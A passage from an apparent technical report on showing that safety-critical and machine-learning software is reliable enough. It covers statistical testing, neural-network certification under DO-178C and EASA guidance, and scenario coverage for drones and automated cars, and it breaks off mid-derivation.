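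Engineers applied the rule to a later reactor design, the UK EPR. EDF and AREVA's *PCSR* (2012), the companies' safety report before construction, proposed 50,000 tests on the final software release, again to support a claim of no more than one failure in 10,000 demands with 99 per cent confidence. The planners used experience from Sizewell B to estimate how long it would take to build the test system and prepare the simulated faults. For a second system, with a claim of only one failure in 100 demands, they proposed 500 tests, slightly more than the 459 that the formula requires. They left out the operators' display because it works continuously and they did not consider statistical testing reasonably practical there.

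The software has to stop changing before such a campaign can begin. When the Office for Nuclear Regulation (2024) inspected functional tests of the protection system for Hinkley Point C, where Britain is building this design, the tests were running on version 1, although version 2 was effectively the one for delivery. Testing an early version helps engineers find faults, but 50,000 clean runs on version 1 would not by themselves support a failure rate for version 2.

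What testers can show depends on the system, the evidence and how much testing someone will pay for. Other authors have often credited Littlewood and Strigini with proving a hard limit of one in 10,000 or one in 100,000, a reading the two rejected in 2011. By then, faster computers had already made much longer simulated campaigns feasible, but in a very long campaign, errors in the test equipment or in the program that checks each answer may matter more than the number of runs.

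*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the industry standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest level, while accepting that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026) sets out the common position of eleven regulators and technical bodies, and considers its existing positions applicable to autonomous systems and machine learning too.

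### Testing the dangerous moments more often

Testers learn little from most flights in calm air. Importance sampling means testing dangerous conditions more often than they occur in service, then correcting for the excess. If a condition makes up a share *q* of real deliveries and *r* of the tests, each failure in that condition counts as *q*/*r* of a failure.

Suppose a drone carries a heavy parcel through a gust on one delivery in 1,000, fails on 1 per cent of those deliveries and otherwise almost never fails. Its overall failure rate is one in 100,000. Testers sampling ordinary deliveries would need about 10 million of them to see 100 failures. If they devote half their tests to heavy parcels in gusts, they can expect 100 failures in 20,000 tests, one five-hundredth as many. To correct for the oversampling, they count each failure as 0.001 ÷ 0.5, or 0.002, of a failure. The estimated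 failure rate is then 0.2 ÷ 20,000, or one in 100,000, as before.

The saving depends on knowing how common the dangerous condition is. If heavy parcels meet gusts on one delivery in 200, the true failure rate is five times the estimate. The saving also depends on knowing which conditions are dangerous. A second fault that affected one delivery in 100,000 in calm air would double the overall failure rate, but the 10,000 calm-air tests would miss it about 90 per cent of the time. Missing a dangerous condition is probably the more serious weakness with a neural network, because its mistakes can be hard to predict.

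Feng and colleagues used a learned form of the method in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). They used records of ordinary driving to train simulated cars to choose when to make a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in, then corrected the results for how rarely people do this. In tests on real tracks, an automated car responded to simulated traffic. The method made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. A thousandfold saving would reduce 275 million miles to 275,000, if it carried over to fatalities and if the simulated drivers behaved enough like real ones. Searching for crashes without this correction can find faults but doesn't give a failure rate.

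Skipping the easy tests would reduce testing further, but it is justified only if a car that can handle a hard situation can also handle milder versions of it. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) tested eight openly available autopilots and found that most were not this consistent. They also warned that some test methods reject cars unfairly by creating situations no car could physically escape. Importance sampling can work for inconsistent autopilots as long as some of the tests still cover easy conditions.

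### Giving credit for what assessors already believe

In the zero-failure rule, 99 per cent confidence means that a system whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 1 per cent chance of passing. It does not mean that a system that passes has a 99 per cent chance of being good enough, because that chance also depends on how likely the system was to be good enough before the test. Bayesian methods include this prior belief, but assessors rarely know enough to specify a probability for every possible failure rate.

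Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less. The assessors state only a probability *θ* that the system's failure probability is no higher than some value *ε*, well below the limit *p*. The method then arranges the rest of their belief in the way least favourable to the system. It puts all of *θ* at exactly *ε* and everything else just above *p*, where a bad system is hardest to catch. After *n* clean tests, the probability that the system meets the limit is at least:

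*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* ÷ [*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)^*n*]

The table applies this to a limit of one failure in 10,000, with *ε* set at one in 100,000.

| Prior belief that the system is ten times better than the limit | Clean tests for 95% | Clean tests for 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32,700 | 51,100 |
| 80% | 17,300 | 35,700 |
| 90% | 8,300 | 26,600 |
| Zero-failure rule, for comparison | 29,956 | 46,050 |

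If the assessor starts out 50 per cent confident in the system, the conservative method takes slightly more tests than the ordinary rule. If the assessor starts out 90 per cent confident, it cuts the number of tests needed to reach 95 per cent by almost three quarters. That saving is justified only if the initial 90 per cent is, and that figure has to come from evidence other than the tests, such as how the developers worked. The method still doesn't make it practical to test for a limit of one failure in a billion hours. An assessor who is already 90 per cent sure that a system fails less than once in 10 billion hours would still need about 830 million hours without a failure to become 95 per cent sure that it meets that limit.

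### A bound on performance for software that adapts

Mandrioli and Maggio (2020), in *Testing Self-Adaptive Software with Probabilistic Guarantees on Performance Metrics*, used scenario theory, a method from control engineering, to set limits on measurements such as recovery time. Testers run the software in randomly drawn situations and record the measurement in each. They then use the theory to calculate what share of future runs should stay within a limit, and with what confidence. In an example with an application that switches between servers, the result is 95 per cent confidence that the average recovery time will be below 42 seconds in 97 per cent of cases.

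If testers use the worst result they have seen as the bound, the zero-failure rule applies again, with a "failure" meaning a run worse than any in the test. Ninety-nine random runs are enough for the 97 per cent claim. To show that a drone recovers from a gust within 20 seconds in 95 per cent of runs, testers would need 59 runs, all within the limit.

Mandrioli and Maggio tried the method on a remote health-care service and a video encoder, both of which adjust themselves while running. The number of tests does not grow with the complexity of the surroundings. Testers don't need a model of how the software interacts with its surroundings, but they do need to draw situations at random from a realistic mix. The method needs relatively little testing because it makes only modest claims. Establishing a bound that holds in 99.99 per cent of runs takes 29,956 runs, the same number as before.

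### What adaptation does to the count

All these calculations assume independent tests of one fixed system. A drone that estimates its parcel's weight and clears its memory after landing can meet this condition if testers count each delivery as one test. Fifty gusts within one delivery are not independent tests, because the same weight estimate affects the drone's response to all of them.

If the drone keeps its memory for longer, the number of independent tests falls further. Suppose the memory builds up over 100 deliveries before the drone clears it. If testers fly 30,000 deliveries without a failure, they have tested only 300 independent histories. They can then conclude, at 95 per cent confidence, only that no more than about one history in 100 is bad. If a bad history causes failures in half of its deliveries, the true failure rate could be as high as one in 200, which is fifty times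 the limit that 30,000 independent tests would have supported.

A drone that learns after every landing never takes the same test twice. If its successive versions have failure probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the chance of a clean campaign is:

(1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ)

This product is never larger than (1 − *p̄*)^*n*, where *p̄* is the average of those probabilities. If the learning does not depend on whether a landing succeeds, 29,956 clean landings therefore support the claim that the past versions had an average failure probability below 1 in 10,000 per landing, but they do not establish a limit for the version that will fly tomorrow. Butler and Finelli noted in 1993 that a program whose failure probability changes over time needs even more testing, because testers would have to estimate the probability separately for each moment of interest.

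### The price of a monthly update

Manufacturers can avoid this problem by freezing the software between updates, but then each new version needs its own evidence. To show a failure rate of no more than one in 10,000 with 95 per cent confidence, a company that updates its drones monthly and restarts testing each time has to run 359,472 tests a year without a failure. If each test flight takes ten minutes, seven drones flying around the clock could barely finish testing one version before the next arrived. The equivalent for cars is 275 million miles a month without causing a death, which would take about 15,000 cars driving day and night.

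Repeated testing also makes wrong decisions more likely. A version whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5 per cent chance of passing, and if all twelve versions in a year were like that, the chance of at least one passing would be 46 per cent. To reduce the yearly chance to 5 per cent, the company would need about 54,600 tests per version, or 655,000 a year. Repeated testing also makes it more likely that a good version will be rejected. Even if every version's failure rate were a tenth of the limit, the chance of completing all twelve campaigns of 29,956 tests without a failure would be less than 3 per cent.

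So there is a strong incentive to reuse old results, but this isn't justified just because a change to the code is small. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that there is no limit to the harm a bad repair can do, and that in some large, much-repaired systems another fix was as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. British nuclear guidance accordingly requires operators to repeat enough of the independent checks after correcting significant faults.

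Old test results carry over most safely when the change cannot affect the function under test. A new billing program on a separate computer should leave the landing tests valid, as long as engineers can show that the program has no route to the flight controls.

Test results can also carry over when testers replay recordings of the old tests through the new software and it gives exactly the same commands. Each flight would then have gone the same way, so the clean record also applies to the new version. If the commands differ in 300 of the 29,956 tests, the testers can fly those 300 again under the same conditions and keep the rest. This works only if the developers didn't use the recordings to create or select the update, and if the software always responds the same way to the same input, which many autopilots don't. A retrained neural network would probably change its commands slightly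 in almost every test, so testers would have to fly almost all of them again.

The company can claim partial credit based on its record with earlier updates. Littlewood and Strigini show that, starting from ignorance, the probability that a development method will succeed next time after succeeding *n* times out of *n* is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). If twelve updates all turned out to fail less than once in 100,000 deliveries, the probability that the thirteenth will do the same is about 93 per cent. With that as the prior belief, the conservative method needs about 22,600 clean tests to reach 99 per cent confidence that the update fails less than once in 10,000 deliveries, roughly half the usual number.

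A fleet of 500 drones making twenty deliveries a day would complete 300,000 deliveries in a month, just enough to support a failure rate of at most one in 100,000 at 95 per cent confidence if none failed. Each version would have to fly over people's houses for a month to produce that evidence. The formula also applies only if the thirteenth update is the same kind of change as the first twelve, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. Results from a year of small adjustments to the landing software would be weak evidence about a month in which the company replaced the whole network.

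## Evidence about how the system was built

Confirming aviation's strictest failure rate would take about 3 billion hours of testing, so manufacturers of flight software rely heavily on evidence about how the software was built. The standard for this evidence is DO-178C, which both the FAA and EASA accept. It suits hand-written programs, but two of its main checks lose most of their value for neural networks, because a network's behaviour comes from training data.

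### What DO-178C requires

Engineers write requirements for the software and refine them until a programmer can write code from them. They must record links from every requirement to the code that implements it, and from all code back to a requirement, so that reviewers can find missing functions and code nobody asked for. At the stricter design assurance levels, someone other than the author must check much of this work.

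The engineers also write tests from the requirements and measure how much of the program the tests run, which is called structural coverage. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. A gap in coverage means either the tests are incomplete or some of the code isn't based on any requirement, but full coverage doesn't prove that the program is correct.

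Suppose a delivery drone must call off a landing when the wind exceeds 8 metres per second and the parcel weighs more than 2 kilograms. A programmer can write this as one line, "wind > 8 and parcel > 2", and a reviewer can match both numbers to the requirement. Three tests satisfy the level A rule. In the first, the wind is 9 and the parcel is 3, and the drone calls off the landing. In the other two, testers reduce only the parcel to 1 or only the wind to 5, and the drone lands.

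### The same decision in a neural network

Now suppose the engineers train a very small network to make this decision from the wind *w* and the parcel weight *m*. It has two neurons:

*h*₁ = max(0, 0.7*w* + 0.9*m* − 2)

*h*₂ = max(0, 0.2*w* − 0.1*m* + 4.5)

The score is *h*₁ − *h*₂, and the drone calls off the landing if the score is above zero.

| Wind (m/s) | Parcel (kg) | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Score | Drone's action | Required action |
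|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 | Calls off | Call off |
| 9 | 1 | 5.2 | 6.2 | −1.0 | Lands | Land |
| 5 | 3 | 4.2 | 5.2 | −1.0 | Lands | Land |
| 8.4 | 2.2 | 5.86 | 5.96 | −0.1 | Lands | Call off |

The first test already runs both neurons' calculations in full. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can give 100 per cent coverage. Here the coverage figure would give testers no reason to try the fourth case, in which the drone makes a landing that the requirement forbids.

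The three original tests would also miss a programmer typing 8.5 instead of 8, but a reviewer tracing that line of code to its requirement would see the wrong number. In the network, no weight represents 8 metres per second or 2 kilograms, so a reviewer has nothing to compare with the requirement.

Repairs are difficult for the same reason. Raising the 0.9 to 1.0 corrects the fourth case by bringing its score to 0.12. But it also raises the score for a wind of 9 and a parcel of 1.9 from −0.1 to 0.09, so the drone calls off a landing it should make.

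An engineer can work out by hand where a two-neuron network goes wrong. A network that finds a landing pad in camera images may have millions of weights, and nobody can write a requirement that lists every pattern of pixels a pad might produce. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned essay on EASA's latest draft guidance, the agency treats the operating conditions that developers declare as a "proxy" for traceability. An inspector can then check that an output occurred within those conditions, which is useful but much weaker than knowing which requirement produced the output.

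### Learning assurance, step by step

EASA's replacement is learning assurance, defined in Issue 02 of its concept paper (2024) as planned work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The resulting model must meet its requirements at a specified level of performance. It must also generalise (work on new data) and be robust (cope with disturbances such as noise).

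Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down one side and verification going up the other. *CoDANN II* (2021), a joint report by EASA and Daedalean, a company developing neural networks for aircraft, describes a W-shaped process that adds steps for data and training. For the network that finds the landing pad, the work would go roughly as follows.

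The engineers first derive requirements for the network from those for the whole landing system. For example, they might require the network to locate the centre of the pad to within 20 centimetres in a stated share of images. They also set requirements for the data, including how complete and accurate it must be and how reliably people must label the pads. They check that the images meet these requirements and represent the conditions of use.

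Next, developers choose the type of network, the training method and the performance measures. They restore some traceability by documenting the path from raw images to finished model, which links each version to its data and training run. If investigators find a batch of mislabelled images, they can identify the versions that were trained on it, although they still can't tell which weights are wrong.

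After training, the engineers verify the model on independent data. They measure its performance, estimate how much worse it could do on new images, and add noise or glare to see whether small changes move its estimate of the pad's position. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA also expects developers and certifiers to be able to justify the model's behaviour, for instance with heatmaps showing which parts of an image influenced the output. Where such explanations give only partial insight, the agency expects additional safety measures.

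Developers train the model on powerful computers, often with software unsuited to an aircraft. After it passes these checks, they convert it to run on a small onboard computer, which may involve rounding the weights. In the two-neuron example, two scores were within 0.1 of the boundary, so a small rounding error could reverse the drone's action. EASA therefore requires applicants to document each transformation and show that it does not degrade the model's behaviour.

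The engineers then verify the converted model on its intended hardware and as part of the complete system. The W-shaped process also includes an independent check of the data and learning before the final verification against the system's requirements. If the manufacturer later changes the onboard computer, it must work out which of these steps to repeat.

### What engineers can prove about a trained network

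One of EASA's objectives, LM-04, asks for quantified limits on how much worse a model may perform on new data. A standard result from learning theory shows why this is difficult. Suppose training could have produced any of *N* different networks, and the engineers used *n* independent examples. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the true error rate is no higher than:

training error + √[(ln *N* + ln(1/*δ*)) ÷ 2*n*]

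If a network has a million weights, each with 256 possible values, then *N* is 256 to the power of a million, and ln *N* is about 5.5 million. With a million training images, the added term is about 1.67, so the formula only guarantees an error rate no more than 167 percentage points above the training error. This is no use to the engineers, because an error rate can't exceed 100% anyway. Reducing the term to one percentage point would take about 28 billion images. Researchers have found tighter bounds than this simple one.

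Testing on fresh images works much better. Because the engineers settled on the network before the test, *N* is 1. With 10,000 independent test images, the added term at 95 per cent confidence is about 1.2 percentage points, so a measured error rate of 1 per cent would support a limit of about 2.2 per cent. This may be good enough for some advisory tools, but it is far above one failure in a million. The limit also holds only if the test images come from the same mix of conditions as the flights.

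In formal verification, a solver searches mathematically for any input that violates a stated property. If it proves that none exists, the result covers every input in the stated range. For the two-neuron network, the property would be that the score is above zero whenever the wind exceeds 8 and the parcel exceeds 2. The solver would find a violation like the one in the table without anyone having to guess where to test.

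*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes Reluplex as the first solver of its kind designed for deep neural networks. Researchers used it to check ten properties of early networks for ACAS Xu, a system that tells aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. Those networks were a favourable case because their inputs were a few physical quantities, such as distance and speed. For the landing-pad network, engineers could prove that slightly brightening a particular image doesn't move the estimated pad by more than a few centimetres, but not that the network finds every pad, because nobody can state that property in terms of pixels.

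*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) says that EASA wants evidence that there are no safety gaps anywhere in the declared conditions, and that providing it becomes a significant engineering problem as the number of varying conditions grows.

### A first agreement at level D

The FAA has started with individual projects. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, describe a Collins tool that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The tool uses a small neural network in place of an algorithm that needed much more computing. Collins chose a function at level D, where the pilot makes the decision, so that the company and the FAA could concentrate on the new kinds of evidence.

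Collins submitted a description of the network and its operating conditions, the training data and process, and test results against the requirements. The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could show compliance and recorded this in a formal issue paper. The network had to meet the usual assurance requirements even though it was only one part of a larger system. The case shows that existing procedures can accommodate a frozen network in an advisory role, but it offers little guidance for a network that controls an aircraft near the ground.

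### Rules and standards still in draft

EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The rules respond to the European Union's AI Act and set out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that they cover supervised learning, which uses training examples labelled by people, and unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled examples. They apply to systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight. A delivery drone that flies without human involvement would probably fall outside the rules, in the category EASA calls advanced automation. The public comment period closed in March 2026, according to Ryan, and EASA appears not to have issued a final rule by December.

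Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which EASA released on 3 June 2026, extends to advanced automation and adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge. Comments closed on 12 August, and in early December EASA's consultation page still offered only the proposed version. EASA's announcement does not mention learning in operation, so the agency's clearest published position is still the one reported with the November 2025 proposal, that certified systems must learn offline. The W-shaped process also depends on offline learning, because a drone that learned in flight would be training after the last verification step.

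The industry standard is also late. SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, are developing it jointly as ARP6983 and ED-324. *ARP6983 / ED-324*, their August 2025 presentation to the FAA, gave June 2026 as the publication target. The committee was then working through about 1,800 comments from its first ballot. In December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December. A study of what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027.

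In Issue 02, EASA said it would initially accept no learned components at levels A or B, which cover the most critical functions, because methods for meeting some of the objectives at the highest levels were not yet available. It allowed unsupervised learning only at level D. It also prohibited the common practice of assigning a component a lower level than the system that contains it.

Levels A and B still appear to be excluded, since Issue 02 is the latest final version. The draft industry standard similarly covers only supervised models that do not adapt, at level C or below. Proposed Issue 03 may relax the rules slightly. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes a proposed one-level reduction for AI that has been shown to make operations safer overall, but never for the most catastrophic failure conditions.

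### From a careful process to a low failure rate

The basic argument for process evidence is that each activity removes a particular kind of error. Independent review catches mistakes that authors overlook in their own work, and tracing catches missing functions. This is a good reason to expect fewer failures, but it provides no estimate of how many fewer.

If level A software never failed dangerously in the 60 million hours flown by the earlier example fleet of 1,000 aircraft, engineers could conclude from the zero-failure rule, with 95 per cent confidence, that it fails dangerously no more than about once in 20 million hours. That bound is fifty times the limit of one in a billion. Engineers could combine the records of fifty such fleets, but only by assuming that the process produces similarly reliable software each time. Accident records are even weaker evidence, because backup equipment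 and alert pilots may have prevented software failures from becoming accidents. Nearly all the experience with certified aircraft also comes from software that people wrote by hand.

Process evidence can also reduce the testing needed, because conservative Bayesian inference requires fewer tests without failures when assessors start with more confidence in the system. However, aviation has no standard way to turn a list of completed objectives into the starting probability this method requires.

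Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned that the draft industry standard emphasises the development process over evaluation of the deployed system. The agency wants applicants to set requirements for measurable properties, including the model's expected error, the confidence in its outputs and its sensitivity to small changes in input. It also wants to know how the model behaves outside its declared conditions and whether the data cover all valid inputs.

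The concern seems justified for neural networks. Two networks trained on the same images from different random starting weights could have the same development records and similar test scores but respond differently to glare. Engineers would find the difference only by examining the finished networks. DO-178C's process also includes examining the finished code closely, through tracing and coverage. When those checks stop working, the remaining process evidence is weaker than for ordinary software.

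The committee argues in its defence that its approach also depends on performance. According to SAE International and EUROCAE, system-level requirements guide performance, data quality and the process, while the restrictions to offline learning and level C limit the risk from a new technology. The W-shaped process also tests the model after training and again after implementation. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much weight to give each kind of evidence.

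Giving more weight to measurements helps at the lower levels. Suppose a function fails only when its network does. Confirming the tolerable rate at level C, one failure in 100,000 hours, would take about 300,000 hours without a failure, which a hundred drones flying day and night could complete in about four months. The same drones would need 34 years at level B and more than 3,000 at level A. The current limits thus confine learned components largely to functions for which an authority can still test whether the process worked. At levels A and B, the authority would have to trust the process without that check and without a long record of similar networks.

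## Describing and sampling the conditions of use

If a hundred drones spent four months flying over the same dry, flat suburb, the results would hold only for places like it. The operational design domain sets out the conditions in which a drone may fly, mostly as continuous ranges, such as any wind below 10 metres per second. Testers can run only a finite number of flights, so they have to choose points within those ranges.

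### From a description to an exact test

Testers usually refine a scenario in three stages. They first describe it in words as a functional scenario, such as a drone carrying a parcel down to a pad when a gust arrives, with someone standing nearby. They then turn it into a logical scenario by naming the parameters and giving each one a range. Finally, they choose one value for each parameter to produce a concrete scenario that a simulator or a test crew can run.

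| Parameter | Range | One exact test |
|---|---|---|
| Steady wind | 0 to 10 m/s | 6 m/s |
| Extra wind in the gust | 0 to 5 m/s | 3 m/s |
| Height at which the gust arrives | 2 to 30 m | 8 m |
| Parcel weight | 0 to 3 kg | 2.4 kg |
| Distance to the nearest person | 2 to 20 m | 5 m |

Some combinations of conditions fall outside the domain even when each value is within its range. For example, a steady wind of 8 metres per second with a gust that adds 4 reaches 12, which is over the limit. Testers therefore also have to record which combinations to leave out.

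Each test needs a pass criterion that helps distinguish careful systems from reckless ones. Li and colleagues give the example of a car approaching a green light at a distance and speed that let it through without slowing down. A careful autopilot and a reckless one would both pass this test.

For cars, the French transport ministry's directorate DGITM (2025) describes UN work that would make about ten "essential" scenarios compulsory for every kind of automated vehicle. Most of these scenarios have parameters, and each one that does covers many specific tests.

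### Ten parameters with five values each

Suppose the drone's testers choose ten parameters and five values for each. That gives 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. At ten minutes a flight, one drone would need about 186 years to try them all. A simulator that ran one landing a second would need 113 days, and an eleventh parameter would raise that to a year and a half.

Pairwise coverage requires much less, only that every value of each parameter appear at least once with every value of every other parameter. Ten parameters with five values each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, so there are 1,125 combinations to cover. Each test covers 45 of them.

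Covering every pair of values among ten parameters with five settings each takes at least 25 tests, because any two parameters have 25 combinations. Forty-five tests are enough. The testers number each parameter's settings from one to five and divide the parameters into five groups of two. A standard design of 25 tests covers every pair of values among five parameters, so they apply it to the five groups, giving both parameters in a group the same-numbered setting. These tests cover every pair of values except those in which two parameters in the same group have differently numbered settings. Each group has 5 × 4 = 20 such pairs, and 20 more tests can cover them in all five groups at once. Computer searches can find somewhat smaller sets.

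Pairwise testing is popular because many faults in ordinary software depend on only one or two conditions. It can miss failures that require three, such as a drone that fails only when a heavy parcel, a gust and a wet pad coincide. Ten parameters with five values each have 15,000 three-way combinations. A set of 45 tests can cover at most 5,400 of these, leaving out at least 64 per cent. Covering them all would take at least 125 tests.

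Failures can also go undetected between the chosen values. If the testers try winds of 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10 metres per second, they will miss a fault that makes a drone misjudge its height only in winds between 6 and 7. An easy remedy is to divide the range into five equal bands and draw wind speeds at random within each band. Nine of the 45 tests then fall in the band from 6 to 8, and the chance that none of them falls between 6 and 7 is about one in 500.

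Testers need the pairwise set to look for faults and a much larger sample to estimate how often the drone fails. The pairwise set contains as many landings in the strongest winds as in the calmest, so it doesn't represent real deliveries. Even if its 45 tests were a random sample of real deliveries, passing all of them would show only that the drone fails less than about 6 per cent of the time.

Ticking off combinations also assumes that one run of each is enough. This depends on what Li and colleagues call determinacy, which means that a car that completes a manoeuvre from one starting point should also complete it from any point it passed through on the way. If an autopilot lacks determinacy, a tick shows only that the car passed that test once. Most of the eight autopilots that Li and colleagues tested lacked determinacy or consistency between hard and easy situations, which test methods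 also assume.

### What MLEAP found about data

Developers of a trained network have to sample the domain twice, once for the training data and once for the tests. EASA therefore commissioned a two-year project, MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval), from the French testing laboratory LNE and two companies, Airbus Protect and Numalis. Among other things, the team looked for ways to measure whether a data set is complete and representative.

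Slides from an EASA (2024) conference define a data set as complete if it sufficiently covers the whole operational design domain, and as representative if its key characteristics have a similar distribution to the inputs the system will receive. These aims conflict. If 2 per cent of deliveries involve heavy parcels in gusts, a representative set of 1,000 landings has only 20 such landings. Developers can add more to cover that condition better, but the set will then overstate how common it is.

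Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues found more than 80 methods and selected about 20 for testing. They report in *MLEAP Final Report* that more than fifteen factors affect the two properties, and that no method they tested could isolate even a few of them. All the methods gave "fuzzy" information that experts then had to interpret.

In one experiment, a team enlarged a set of photographs of damaged aircraft by adding altered copies, a common way to get more training data. On one measure, this made the data more complete but less representative. The additions didn't change the pattern of which neurons in the network responded, so the team concluded that the network was learning nothing from them.

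The same dataset had 522 test images of dents but only three of lightning strikes. If the network got all three right, its true failure rate on lightning strikes could still be as high as 63 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. An off-the-shelf checking tool usefully flagged blurred images and near-duplicates, but such a tool can't identify kinds of damage that nobody photographed.

Recordings of air traffic controllers were harder still. The team tried four ways of turning speech into numbers so that a computer could compare recordings by meaning, but none captured it. The methods did better on tables with a few clearly defined variables. One of them searches for the broadest combinations with too few examples, such as a wet pad at dusk in any wind, but its results depend on how many examples someone decides are enough.

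Galibert and colleagues recommend that developers use the domain to decide what data to collect before training, then use the trained model's mistakes to find where the data need improving. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't give an authority a numerical pass mark for data.

### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448 is the standard for hazards in cars that arise without any breakdown. Because engineers don't know all the situations a car will meet, the standard sorts scenarios into four areas, according to whether engineers know about them and whether the car handles them safely.

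| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car follows a clear lane marking in daylight | Low sun hides a pedestrian from the camera |
| Unknown | Nobody has thought of a carnival procession, but the car would stop for it | Nobody has thought of a lorry painted with life-size cyclists, and the car would brake hard behind it |

Engineers deal with the known unsafe area by changing the car or by narrowing its use. They might add a radar that can detect the pedestrian, or stop the car from driving itself when the sun is low. They then repeat the test to confirm that the scenario has moved into the known safe area.

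The unknown unsafe area shrinks only when someone discovers the hazards in it. Engineers search for them through analysis, randomised simulation and long drives on ordinary roads. Each discovery first enlarges the known unsafe area, so a good search makes the car look worse for a while, even though it is no more dangerous than before.

The standard requires manufacturers to show that the remaining risk is acceptable, using justifications like those behind the emergency-braking example. It doesn't require them to remove every scenario from either unsafe area. The number of scenarios is a poor measure of the remaining risk, because one hazard that a car meets every week matters more than a hundred that it might meet once in a century.

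### The UN's mix of evidence

The UN's rules for automated driving combine several kinds of evidence because each kind has gaps. One example is the scenario in which another car cuts in ahead.

Auditors look first at how the manufacturer manages safety throughout the system's life and how it chose its scenarios. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that regulators audit the scenario analysis to ensure it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions. Auditors could find that the manufacturer never considered a motorcycle cutting in, but they can't determine from an audit how the car would respond.

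Simulation can run the cut-in at thousands of speeds and distances. UN News reports that virtual tools must meet strict credibility criteria. Track tests are one way to check whether they do. If the simulated car stops two metres short of the other vehicle and the real one stops half a metre short, all the simulated results are in doubt. Track tests use real tyres and brakes, but a crew can run only a few tests.

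On public roads the car meets unscripted traffic, although dangerous cut-ins are rare. After approval, manufacturers must monitor the cars and report significant safety events, and each car must store safety-relevant data. The resulting data form the largest sample, but they come from people who already rely on the system.

As of early December 2026, the rules exist as two legal texts with different status. Twelve parties, including the United States, China and the European Union, voted the global technical regulation, No. 26, into the UN's registry on 24 June, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). It takes effect in a country only when that country writes it into its own law.

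UN Regulation No. 185 is still a draft in its six-month waiting period. Under the United Nations notice, it will take effect when that period ends unless more than a fifth of the parties to the agreement object. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that more than half of the 62 parties voted on it in June, all in favour. The thirteen objections needed to block it therefore seem unlikely.

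Work on the details continues. According to GlobalAutoRegs, in October Britain listed requirements in the draft that have no assessment method, and assessment methods that match no requirement. Japan asked for a closer look at end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decision-making. One of its concerns was that testers may struggle to reproduce such a system's behaviour, which would weaken any claim based on scenario coverage. A companion guidance document went to the UN forum's November session.

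The European Union already has rules of its own, which set the parameters for traffic scenarios and the criteria for judging a manufacturer's results.

### The parameters nobody listed

Coverage is the percentage of listed conditions that were tested, so it doesn't account for conditions missing from the list. For example, the drone might mistake the reflection of a bright window in a garden pond for its landing pad. If none of the ten parameters describes reflections and the test site has no pond, the drone could pass all 9,765,625 combinations and still land in a pond when in use. DGITM (2023), in its guidance on using scenarios to demonstrate safety, left the evaluation of completeness for later.

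Standards writers have several options. One is to limit the duty to reasonably foreseeable conditions, which makes the manufacturer's task finite but invites disputes after accidents, when the conditions involved will seem easy to foresee. Another is to audit the search for scenarios as well as the list, by checking who took part and which accident records they read. This should produce better lists, but like other process evidence, it can't show how many hazards a good search misses.

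Unscripted operation is a stronger answer because it can expose drones to hazards, such as ponds, that nobody listed. If drones make 100,000 ordinary deliveries without any new kind of failure, the zero-failure rule gives 95 per cent confidence that all the unlisted hazards together cause fewer than about three failures in 100,000 deliveries. If new kinds do turn up, testers can use the Good-Turing estimate, in which the chance that the next delivery reveals yet another kind of failure is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of deliveries. Five such kinds in 100,000 deliveries would put it at about one in 20,000. Both calculations apply only to places like those where the drones flew, so a year of deliveries in a town without ponds would not show how the drones handle ponds.

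The remaining answer is to keep adding scenarios to the list after approval, although this means someone has to be surprised by a situation before it is added. DGITM's 2025 paper includes experience from service among the sources of new scenarios. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in September 2026 the UN's working party on automated vehicles set up a task force on exchanging scenario-relevant information, which could allow every manufacturer to test for a situation that surprised one of them.

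### When the system changes what it meets

So far the mix of conditions has been a fact about the world that testers try to copy. An adaptive system can change the mix through its own choices. Let *q*ᵢ be the share of deliveries in condition *i* and *f*ᵢ the failure rate in that condition. The overall failure rate is:

*F* = *q*₁*f*₁ + *q*₂*f*₂ + … + *q*ₙ*f*ₙ

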